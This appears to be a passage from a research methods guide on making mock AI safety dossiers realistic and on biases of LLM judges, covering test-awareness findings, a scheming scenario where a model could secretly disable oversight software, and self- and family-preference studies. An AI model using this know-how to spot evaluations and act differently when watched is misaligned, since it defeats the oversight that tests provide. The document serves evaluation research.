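The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In March and April 2026, researchers retested it by pairing each of ten invented Petri transcripts about shutdown and scheming with ten real conversations and showing every pair in both orders. When the invented transcript came second, its average win rate was 30 to 43 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 points higher with Claude Opus 4.5.

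Showing transcripts in pairs also raised the invented ones' win rate. When the same judges rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every invented one averaged lower than every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, with the order balanced, the invented transcripts won 28–45% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4–7% with Opus 4.5.

The retest covered two judges from one developer and only ten real conversations. It does not overturn the improvement that Kissane and colleagues found, but it makes the 32.8% hard to interpret on its own. A preference for the second position would not favour real materials unless the order differed between conditions. In a small trial with audits built from the same kind of real materials, Opus 4.5 was never fooled in 50 comparisons, even when the invented transcript was in the favoured second position.

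Ratings of single texts can be unreliable. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests, and that its scores clustered around a few values. Because of the clustering, a small improvement in a dossier may not change its score, while a slightly larger one may make the score jump.

### A procedure for dossiers

The same comparison works for mock safety documents, with some changes.

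1. Collect real system cards and incident logs, and cut passages that match the mock ones in length and purpose. A four-page card next to a 210-page one would give itself away. When Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one test among many real conversations, it seemed to exploit differences in length. Compare cards with cards and logs with logs, and replace the names of companies and products in both, since the judge may recognise a published card.

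2. Show each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose the judge takes the mock ambulance card for the real one in 15 of 50 comparisons when it comes first and in 27 of 50 when it comes second. The balanced win rate is 42%. A study that always put the mock card second would report 54% and conclude that it was more convincing than real cards.

3. Have the judge score every document alone, real ones included. The real documents show how often the judge raises a false alarm.

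4. Compare real documents with each other. Kissane and colleagues found that harmful real conversations tended to lose to ordinary ones. If a real card for a medical device wins only 30% of its comparisons with other real cards, 30% is a more sensible target for the ambulance card than 50%.

5. Use at least two judges, one of them the approving model, in conversations separate from the approval task. Judges differ greatly in how well they detect tests.

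6. Read the judges' reasons and count the recurring ones. "Every incident has a neat resolution" gives an editor something to correct, while a low win rate alone does not.

Corrections belong in the fact sheet and the shared text. Real cards are good examples of untidiness. The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that 13 of 16 participants in one trial and 14 of 16 in another could not have finished in time without the model. It also reports that teams had "significant operational issues" and that the model showed poor judgment about novelty. A mock card could mention that two weeks of pilot data were lost, as long as the loss has no bearing on the gap.

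The realism ratings come from a model that has been told to look for a test. The approving model hasn't, so the experimenters also need to record any suspicion it expresses unprompted. They save its answer and, where available, its reasoning, and a separate model flags each run in which the approving model treats its own situation as artificial. Searching for the word "test" wouldn't work, because system cards are largely about tests. The separate model should flag "This looks designed to see whether I notice the missing report" but not "The system lacks outside testing", which is an ordinary remark about the dossier. Any guess about the test's purpose is also worth recording.

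Before the approving model decides, nobody should ask it whether the dossier reads as a test. In the discussion of *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (2025), one researcher reported that models sometimes took the question as evidence of a test.

The raw rate also needs a baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam voiced suspicion in safety tests and on real prompts. The rates were similar except on a test of attempts to break the model's safeguards. The report also cautions that a model that voices no suspicion may still be aware of being tested. The approval experiment could use real deployment paperwork as its baseline, if an organisation will share some. There is reason to expect real material to help, because OpenAI found in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that models took replayed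 real conversations for tests about as often as they did live ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

### Suspicion from the prose and from the decision

Better editing can reduce the suspicion that comes from how a dossier is written, but not the suspicion that comes from what the approving model has to do with it. The 2025 study of scheming tests, in which a model could secretly disable the software overseeing it, shows how hard the second kind can be to remove. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that the original scenarios were tests at 0.9 to 0.98. The researchers had a model lengthen the scenarios, soften the dilemma, and add jargon and typing errors. After two rounds of rewriting with all these changes, Sonnet's estimate was still 0.80 to 0.90. When the researchers stopped asking the rewriting model to preserve the scenario's central conflict, Sonnet began to take the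 text for real.

The judge's reasons support the same conclusion. They included a direct contradiction in the instructions in 97% of cases and threats to the AI in 89%, and neither is necessary for an approval experiment. But in 74% of cases they also included embedded internal documents of a kind people rarely show to an AI, which exactly describes a dossier pasted into a prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model and its stated probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so the order of the reasons is more useful than the figures.

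Experimenters can separate the two sources by varying the text and the task independently. They give the approving model either the hybrid dossier or one written entirely by people from the same fact sheet, and ask it either to decide on deployment or to do something routine, such as checking the dates in the log. These invented figures are the shares of runs with voiced suspicion:

| Dossier | Approve or refuse | Check the dates |
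|---|---|---|
| With model-written passages | 62% | 21% |
| Entirely human-written | 50% | 6% |

Replacing the model-written prose lowers suspicion by 12 points when the model has to decide, while replacing the decision lowers it by 44 points even when people wrote every word. More editing of the model-written passages would therefore be a poor use of time. Part of the remaining 50% may come from the facts, for example if the missing report is the only flaw in an otherwise perfect pilot, and human templates would not fix that either.

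Changing the situation can help a little, as it did in the rewritten shutdown scenario. The approval could be one item on a longer release checklist, with no deadline and no reminder that lives are at stake. But real approvals of ambulance software are also high-stakes, and a request with nothing serious in it would no longer test the decision the researchers care about.

The experimenters should measure the effect of any remaining suspicion. In a random share of runs, they can add a sentence telling the model the purpose of the exercise. Some of these runs would describe it as a check on whether reviewers notice missing evidence, and others as a check on whether reviewers are too cautious. If the gap effect is 30 points with no added sentence, 48 with the first and 12 with the second, the result depends heavily on what the model believes about the exercise, and a claim about its behaviour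 in real deployments would be weak. If all three figures are close to 30, suspicion probably has little effect on the result.

Dropping the runs in which the model voiced suspicion can create a new bias. If the missing report itself arouses suspicion, the filter would remove more runs from the gap version than from the complete one, and the remaining runs would no longer be comparable. An approval given under suspicion is also still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It is better to report the approval rates for all runs alongside the rate of suspicion for each version.

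### Model-like prose in real documents

Developers may use language models to draft real safety documents, so prose that sounds like a model's is not in itself a sign of a test. No published count of how often they do this for system cards or incident reports has turned up. One of the few public details is a statement by David Robinson, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, said he had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. A human lead writer may still have used a model for some passages.

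The age of the comparison documents matters. If all the real cards date from before 2022, a judge can pick out the mock card by its model-like wording, and the experimenters may spend weeks removing a style that an approving model would also see in current real documents. Recent cards avoid this problem because any model-like wording common in real documents will appear on both sides of the comparison. To check whether a judge equates such wording with a test, the experimenters can have the writing model rephrase several real passages without changing their facts. If the judge then rates the rephrased passages as less realistic than the originals, it is reacting to the style, and the experimenters should discount its verdict on the mock card by the same amount.

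## Choosing approving models when related models may favour each other

An approving model may judge a dossier more favourably because of who wrote it, even if the dossier passes for real paperwork. Language models in general may favour model-written text over human text, whichever model wrote it. A model may also show *self-preference*, extra favour for its own text, or *family preference*, extra favour for text by another model of the same developer or lineage. If a Claude model approves a Claude-written ambulance dossier more often than a human-written one, any of these could be the reason. Having a GPT model write the dossier instead would remove self-preference and family preference, but not a general preference for model-written text.

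### The shared taste for model-written text

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models prefer model-written text to human-written text, using descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B). The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. Research assistants also chose between the human descriptions and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written which.

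| Items | Writer of the model text | Models chose the model text | People chose the model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The product descriptions are the closest match to text written from a dossier, because GPT-4 first reduced each human advert to a list of features without any prose, and the models wrote from that list. For the films, the models had only the title and the year, so their summaries could tell the story differently. The models' preferences differed most from people's on the products, where the facts varied least, which suggests that fixing the facts does not remove the models' preference.

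The human side of the comparison is weak because only 13 human assistants took part, six for each type of item, and they could say they had no preference, whereas the models had to pick one. These weaknesses can't explain all of the 53-point difference for GPT-4's product descriptions, but they make the exact figure unreliable.

Models show a similar preference when they rate one text at a time. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase 2,000 human passages and rate every version from 1 to 5. When the prompt asked about quality, GPT-3.5 rated the paraphrases 0.13 to 0.20 points higher than the originals, and Llama 2 rated them 0.21 to 0.37 points higher. GPT-3.5 rated Llama's paraphrases slightly above its own on both sets of passages (4.19 against 4.13, and 4.13 against 4.06),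 so its scores fit a general preference for model prose better than a preference for self-generated text, which is how Chen and colleagues describe the results.

### Evidence on a model's own text

Because the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, the data from Laurito and colleagues can also show whether a model favours its own descriptions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from 21,828 valid choices. The reanalysis subtracts how much a writer's text appeals to every model and how much each chooser favours model text in general. The own-model premium is the preference that remains when a model reads its own text.

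That premium was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The model that wrote a text was the one that chose it most often in only 4 of 15 cases. A premium of five points would very probably have shown up in the data, but a premium of two or three could have gone unnoticed. By comparison, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

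Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business. The underlying counts are public, so others can check the result.

The reanalysis also shows that results from a single pair of writer and judge can mislead. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, the order of the two texts decided 72% of the items, compared with 26% when other models had written the description. This made Llama seem to disfavour its own descriptions, which it chose only 63% of the time. Among the items on which Llama made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own text 83% of the time, slightly more often than it chose other models' texts.

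Missing answers can also create a false appearance of preference. In three runs of one film comparison, GPT-3.5 gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers out of 500, and it chose GPT-4 summaries in 54%, 66% and 70% of its valid answers. An approving model that reads one dossier avoids the problem of order, but it can still give unusable answers. If it replies "approve subject to conditions" more often to one writing model's dossiers, dropping those runs could make it appear to have a preference when it has none. Experimenters should decide in advance how to count such answers and report their number for each writing model.

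Studies in which models grade answers to prompts have found self-preference in some models but not all. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, including their own. Three trained human raters also scored each answer for comparison. A model showed self-preference if it scored its own answers higher than expected from the human ratings and its usual leniency.

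The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all for faithfulness to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a shift of that size could still change a ranking. Most models also showed less self-preference for summaries than for open questions. This is encouraging for dossiers, which have to follow given facts as summaries do. However, the summarisation data were older and may have been in the judges' training data.

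Newer models also differ in whether they favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of nearly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the study paired answers whose scores were at most 0.25 apart. According to Żatuchin's review, eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. More capable judges were not reliably fairer. Yang and colleagues also found that scoring an answer on several separate dimensions reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. An approval experiment could likewise ask for separate ratings of testing, oversight and incidents before the decision, but that would change the task and might point the approving model to the gap.

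Later studies cast doubt on some earlier reports of self-preference. Żatuchin's review cites Roytburg and colleagues, who found that only about half of previously reported cases held up when compared with the judge's own voting pattern. It also cites Guey and Bougault, who used a program to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, although their test could have missed effects smaller than 13 points.

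### Evidence on relatives

The evidence for family preference is more consistent. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so self-preference can't explain the results.

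The table shows how often the judges preferred each family's answers. If a judge picked a different winner after the order of the answers changed, each answer got half a point.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
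| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average lift was 6.7 points. It barely changed when Awuni and colleagues accounted for the answers' length, their similarity in style and their quality as ranked by the panel. On 248 comparisons they also used two human researchers' verdicts as an independent measure of quality, and the lift remained. The two researchers agreed on only about two thirds of the items they labelled, so this check could have missed smaller differences in quality.

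The average lift fell from 6.7 points to 3.7 without the Qwen judge, so its size depends on the panel. The judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Those pairs count as ties, which hides any real family preference in them. The lift was positive in all four families in this study, but its size is too uncertain for an experimenter to plan around exactly 6.7 points.

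Other studies mostly found an effect in the same direction. In the data from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Żatuchin's review reports that Philipp and colleagues, using physicians as the reference, found lifts on clinical material of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Gemma. The exception is the pair of GPT models in the data from Laurito and colleagues, which supported each other 2.2 points less than expected. With only one such pair, this could easily be chance.

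*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that also process images favour their own captions or those of related models. Each of twelve models captioned 4,500 photographs and scored all 54,000 captions one at a time. All twelve favoured their own captions, and models in some families favoured one another. The study reports standardised scores, which show how far a model's rating of its own captions stands out from the other ratings but not how many points the bias adds.

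### Models that write the test and grade it

If one model drafts the dossiers, gives the approvals and interprets the results, the experiment repeats an arrangement that Xu and colleagues tested with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 all translated each set of model-written source texts, and the model that had written the set graded the translations. For translations from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish or Luo into English, every model ranked itself first on average. Claude's average rank was 1.12 out of 3 when it graded itself, 1.56 when Gemini graded it and 1.78 when GPT-4.1 did.

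Grading by the models accounted for only part of the advantage. When an independent translation metric did the grading, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the models also did the grading, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

The result matters less for dossiers in English. When the models wrote the source texts in English, the bias was at most about 0.15 places and went in both directions. In a separate test with English chat prompts, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

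*Silencer* gives another reason not to let the writing model help design the experiment. It measured how much better seven models did on tests they had written than on human-written ones, relative to the average score of a group of reference models. The advantage was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model taking its own test tends to repeat the mistake it made when writing the key. Language style accounted for 15% and 9%.

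A deployment dossier doesn't come with a correct decision, so somebody has to decide which missing evidence justifies a refusal. If a GPT model labels a red-team report as unnecessary for the ambulance card, a GPT approving model may well approve the card without one, and the researchers would mistake the models' shared judgment for sound approval. People should therefore choose which evidence to leave out and write down the expected decision for each gap.

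### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what a model's own text is compared with. When the alternative is a human text, a general preference for model prose can look like self-preference, as it did in GPT-3.5's ratings of the paraphrases. Laurito and colleagues also always used a human text as the alternative, but their data included every combination of writer and chooser, so Żatuchin could separate the two preferences. To show that a Claude model favours itself, an approval experiment needs dossiers written by other models, because comparing only Claude-written and human-written dossiers can't separate the two preferences.

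Differences in answer quality can also look like differences in favouritism. Awuni and colleagues found that the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's. This gap reflected answer quality, since every judge rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, both families' answers got the same lift of 7.6 points from their own family's judge.

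A model may also favour a passage because it agrees with the content. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered a question from two passages, one retrieved and one model-written. The own-model premium was 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats what the model already believes, so we can't tell whether the model prefers the passage because it wrote it or because it agrees with the answer. Using a fact sheet prevents most of this problem. In a freely drafted dossier, the writing model also chooses which safeguards to mention, and an approving model from the same family may find exactly those safeguards convincing.

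The age and size of the judges probably matter as well, and the newer and larger judges in two studies showed more favouritism. In *Play Favorites*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed clear self-preference and the older Claude models almost none. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family lift of 4.6 points with small judges and 6.7 with large ones. Neither comparison proves that self-preference or family preference grows with capability, but they give no reason to expect a stronger approving model to be free of either.

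### From comparisons to the approval of one dossier

A forced choice exaggerates small preferences. Suppose an approving model rates a Claude-written dossier 7.1 and an equivalent GPT-written one 7.0. If it has to choose between them, it picks the Claude-written dossier every time. If it reads them separately and approves anything above 6, it approves both, and the preference has no effect. A preference affects approvals mainly when a dossier is close to the approval threshold, as many gap versions will be.

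*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) has the setup closest to a yes-or-no approval. Twelve models judged outputs one at a time, answering only whether each met requirements such as "no commas". The researchers measured how often a judge passed outputs that had failed, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

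On simple writing instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges were clearly above 1. On medical answers, where the requirements leave more room for interpretation, they ran from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.93. The highest ratio was about 20, for GPT-5 on program code. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were right, so this ratio is based on rare errors, and a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program may simply overlook it again while checking. Several of the models showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two outputs directly than in these single verdicts.

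These ratios measure leniency towards failures, the kind of error that distorts a gap effect. Suppose a model approves 80% of complete dossiers and 40% of gap versions when an unrelated model wrote them. With a ratio of 1.3, it would approve 52% of the gap versions it wrote itself. If its approval of complete dossiers stayed at 80%, the gap effect would fall from 40 points to 28. An equal increase in approval for both versions would leave the gap effect unchanged, but Pombal and colleagues' measure covers only failed outputs, so it can't show whether the increase would be equal.

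Several features of these experiments have no counterpart in a deployment decision:

- In most of them, the text itself was on trial. The judge graded an answer, a caption or a translation. In a dossier the text only describes the ambulance assistant, and the approving model has to judge the assistant. The product descriptions that Laurito and colleagues used are closer to this.
- The judges read texts written entirely by one model, which gave any preference more to act on than a hybrid dossier would.
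- The question was usually about quality. When Chen and colleagues asked how suitable a passage was for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5's preference for model text almost disappeared (0.00 to 0.09 points). Llama 2's grew on one set of passages and shrank on the other. A prompt that asks whether the evidence supports deployment may therefore give style less influence than one that asks for an overall assessment, but this depends on the model.

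The newest judges that Pombal and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and much of the other evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models. Some 2026 models can usually recognise text written by their own developer's models, but that does not show that they favour it. The older figures are most useful as a list of effects to check for, and a pilot with the actual approving models would be more informative than any of them.

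### Keeping families apart or mixing them

The simplest precaution is to use a writing model from a developer whose models are not being tested. Every approving model then reads the same dossiers, and none reads text written by itself or a closely related model. This suits a study with a small budget, or one that only needs to know how a few models respond to a gap.

An approving model may be related to the generator even if it comes from a different company. Pombal and colleagues point out that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's outputs. Koyama and colleagues suspect that the models in their results favoured each other because of reused components and shared training material, which models from different companies can also have in common. Desai and colleagues found that other models usually mistook Moonshot's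 Kimi K3 for Claude, which also suggests that models from different companies can have similar styles.

Some experimenters may prefer to use the models they already have and let each approving model skip the dossiers from its own family. This creates a new problem, because the approving models then read different texts. In an invented example, three approving models behave identically, each approving 70% of the dossiers written by developer A's model, 60% of those by B's and 50% of those by C's.

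| Approving model's developer | Dossiers it reads | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Written by B and C | 55% |
| B | Written by A and C | 60% |
| C | Written by A and B | 65% |

C's model looks 10 points more permissive than A's only because it never read its own family's less persuasive dossiers. A study that compares approving models should give them all the same set of dossiers.

The alternative is to have every approving model read every writing model's dossiers, so that the experiment includes both related and unrelated pairs. The experimenters can then measure family preference directly and report the results with and without the related pairs. They also learn about a situation that may occur in practice, since a company could easily use the same model to draft and review its safety documents. This design requires more runs and several writing models, preferably more than one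 from each family so that the experimenters can distinguish self-preference from family preference.

Including related pairs should have only a small effect on the averages. With three writing models, a third of the dossiers come from an approving model's own family, so a lift of 6 points on those dossiers would raise its average approval rate by 2 points. If the lifts varied between approving models as much as they did across Awuni and colleagues' four families, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, the averages would shift by up to 1.7 points relative to one another. That is too small to matter for most comparisons, but those lifts were measured on choices between two answers and may not carry over to approvals.

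In grading, the usual remedy for self-preference is a panel of judges from several model families. Pombal and colleagues and Koyama and colleagues both found that such panels reduce it. A panel would not help here, because the experiment is about the decision of one approving model, and a majority vote would hide that decision.

For most studies, testing every pairing of writing model and approving model is the better design. A writing model from an unrelated family is enough when there is only one approving model, or when the budget doesn't cover several sets of dossiers. Even then, a small set written by a model from the approving model's own family is worth adding as a check.

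Neither design controls for a preference for model-written prose that models share across families. Suppose an approving model accepts 50% of human-written dossiers, 65% of dossiers by unrelated models and 68% of dossiers by its own family, all from the same fact sheets. Keeping families apart removes only 3 points of the 18-point gap between own-family and human-written dossiers. An experimenter who saw only the two model-written sets would conclude that the choice of writing model hardly matters, and would miss that model-written prose was raising approvals. Detecting this effect requires human-written dossiers based on the same facts, which every approving model should read.

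## Testing whether the writing model drives the approvals

A *crossed design* measures whether model-written prose raises approvals in general, and how much a result depends on which model wrote the dossiers and how closely that model is related to the approving model. Every writing model drafts every brief, with and without the evidence gap. People write dossiers from the same fact sheets, and every approving model judges the whole set. Comparing model-written dossiers with human-written ones, without crossing the models, measures only the general effect.

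### The crossed design

Suppose developers A, B and C each supply one writing model and one approving model. With 50 briefs, the writing models produce 300 dossiers and people write another 100. Each approving model judges each dossier four times, for a total of 4,800 decisions. Each pairing of a writing model with an approving model is a *cell*, which contains 200 decisions on gap versions and 200 on complete ones.

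The test on the hybrid dossiers shows whether the study's results depend on the writing model. Repeating it on the additional set written entirely by models shows how large that dependence can be.

The closest published experiment concerns job applications. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used ten jobs with fifty candidates each and had eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of those models then scored all the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models' letters they preferred. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the evaluators' averages, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below.

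The largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points when the evaluators also saw the CV, which stated the facts directly. A dossier with complete and fixed facts may likewise reduce the writing model's effect. Even so, in the worst pairing of models, the choice of writing model put about two of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones.

Pagan and colleagues also had the evaluators score each CV without a letter. Experimenters can copy this control by showing the approving models only the fact sheet and measuring how often they approve without any prose.

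Stored answers and changes to hosted models can spoil the repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a large study of model judges, reports that 99.8% of repeated judgments were at first identical because the service that passed on the requests was returning stored answers. Experimenters should check that every response has its own identifier. Hosted models can also change or disappear during a study, so sending the requests in random order is safer because a change then affects all the writers' dossiers equally.

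### The terms of the model

The analysis divides the approval rate in each cell into five parts:

approval = average + writer effect + approver effect + same-family premium + noise

In symbols, for writing model *i* and approving model *j*:

*y*<sub>ij</sub> = μ + *w*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub> + γ*s*<sub>ij</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

The writer effect *w* is the amount by which a writing model's dossiers raise or lower approval across all approving models. The approver effect *a* is an approving model's leniency towards all dossiers. The same-family premium γ applies only when both models come from the same developer (*s* = 1). The noise *e* includes chance variation and any effect specific to one writer-approver pair, such as an approving model's tendency to favour the way one unrelated writer describes incidents.

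Leniency needs its own term because it varies so much between judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Two models differed by up to 219 points on the same essays, even though all twelve agreed about equally well with human scores. Averaging repeated scores made each model more consistent but not more accurate. *CyclicJudge* (2026) tested for differences between judges on answers by five models to two benchmarks, and also found clear differences in all ten cases.

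### A worked example

These invented figures are the percentages of gap dossiers that each approving model accepts.

| Approving model | Written by A | Written by B | Written by C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
| B | 50 | 46 | 30 | 42 |
| C | 44 | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| Average | 52 | 42 | 32 | 42 |

The table has no noise. It starts from an average of 40 for unrelated pairs and adds writer effects of +10, 0 and −10, approver effects of +6, 0 and −6, and a constant same-family premium of 6 points. A good analysis should recover the 6-point premium.

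Differences between figures within a row mostly reflect the writer effect. Approver A accepts 62% of A's dossiers and an average of 41% of the others, a gap of 21 points. The same comparison gives 6 points for B and −9 for C. All the approving models tend to accept A's dossiers and reject C's, which makes approver A seem strongly biased toward its own family's work and approver C seem biased against its own.

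Comparing figures within a column keeps the dossiers the same and changes the approving model. Approver A approves 62% of A's dossiers, while the others approve 47% on average, a difference of 15 points. The difference is 6 points for B's dossiers and −3 for C's. This comparison removes the writer effect, but leniency still distorts the result because approver A is lenient and approver C is strict with every writer's dossiers.

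The three same-family cells, on the table's diagonal, average 46, and the other six average 40. The difference of 6 is the true premium. Every writer and every approver appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, so their effects cancel in the subtraction.

| Developer | Comparison within the row | Comparison within the column | Both effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
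| C | −9 | −3 | 6 |

Each figure in the last column is the cell's value minus its row and column averages plus the overall average, all multiplied by *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of developers. For A, the sum is 62 − 48 − 52 + 42 = 4, and with three developers the factor is 1.5, which gives 6. If the true premiums differ between developers, this method pulls each estimate towards their average, halfway in the case of three developers, so it is a poor way to find out which developer's model has the strongest preference. If some cells are missing, simple averages no longer cancel the effects, and the experimenters need to fit the statistical model by regression.

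### Published comparisons within rows and columns

The row comparison has misled people with real data. In Awuni and colleagues' study of four open-weight families, the row figures correlated with the quality of each family's answers at 0.95, so they mostly measured quality. The column figures correlated with quality at −0.24.

Comparing columns was enough in that study because its judges chose between two answers. Every judge saw the same pairs and gave one point per pair, either to one answer or split between both. All the judges therefore gave the same total, and none could be more lenient than another. With yes-or-no approvals, a model can accept every dossier or none, so the analysis must also remove differences in leniency.

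In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write tests and a panel of models answer them. They compared each model's accuracy on its own family's tests with its accuracy on other families' tests. The differences were mostly modest and not always positive. But because this compares the same model's scores on different tests, a family that writes easy questions would seem to have an advantage on its own tests.

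The self-preference figures from the cover-letter study have the same problem. With the CV attached, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average score, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the evaluators as a group also scored these models' letters above average, by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 points. Subtracting those margins leaves about 0.12 for DeepSeek, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini, so the group shared most of Gemini's apparent preference for its own letters.

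Using only one writing model can also distort a comparison of approving models. In the worked example, approver A is really 6 points more lenient than approver B, and B is 6 points more lenient than C. But A and B tie at 46% on B's dossiers, because the premium offsets B's greater strictness, and B and C tie at 30% on C's dossiers.

### Smaller checks for studies with one writing model

Researchers who can't run the full design can still compare the writing model with unrelated models. *CausalVerify* (2026) tested how well models carry out causal analyses, and GPT-4o had worded some of the task descriptions. GPT-4o was right on 62.9% of those tasks and 60.0% of the others, a difference of 2.9 points. Six other models were right on 51.2% and 46.1%, a difference of 5.1 points. The tasks GPT-4o had worded were easier for the other models too, and GPT-4o gained no special advantage from them.

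*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) applies the same logic to two sets of coding tasks built by different models. It uses models that helped build neither set as the control, and finds no systematic advantage for the builders.

For dossiers, the check needs a second set from another source, such as the human-written set. Suppose approver A accepts 62% of the dossiers written by a related model and 40% of the human-written ones, while the unrelated approvers accept 47% and 31% on average. Approver A's acceptance rate is 22 points higher for the related model's dossiers than for the human-written ones, and the unrelated approvers' rate is 16 points higher, so the premium is 6 points.

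Another common check is to regenerate the material with a second model. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce a new version of a test that GPT-4.1 had generated. The models' scores shifted slightly, but their ranking held. This is useful evidence for a study that only ranks models, but weaker evidence for approval rates, because a writing model could raise every rate by 10 points without changing the ranking.

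### Human-written dossiers as an anchor

The writer effects compare the three writing models only with one another, so detecting an effect that all three share requires the human-written dossiers. These dossiers have no same-family premium because no approving model is related to the people who wrote them.

Suppose approvers A, B and C accept 40%, 34% and 28% of the human-written gap dossiers, an average of 34%. Without the same-family premium, dossiers written by A, B and C would have average approval rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. Compared with human writing, A's writing raises approvals by 16 points, B's raises them by 6, and C's lowers them by 4. The effect of model-written prose in this example depends on which model wrote it, so someone who tested only C's dossiers would wrongly conclude that model-written prose makes approving models stricter.

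If people can write dossiers for only 15 of the 50 briefs, the comparison should use the model-written dossiers for the same 15. At least two people should write the human dossiers, as with the skeletons.

Human-written dossiers can't correct for stray content in the model-written ones. If A's writing model adds a safeguard that approver A weighs more heavily than the other approvers do, the same-family premium will include the effect of that safeguard. Spiliopoulou and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding a human quality score for every text to their regression and letting its effect vary by judge. For dossiers, reviewers who aren't told who wrote each one could rate the strength of its safety evidence. This adjustment assumes that people and models share other preferences, such as for longer texts, so the claims still need checking against the fact sheet.

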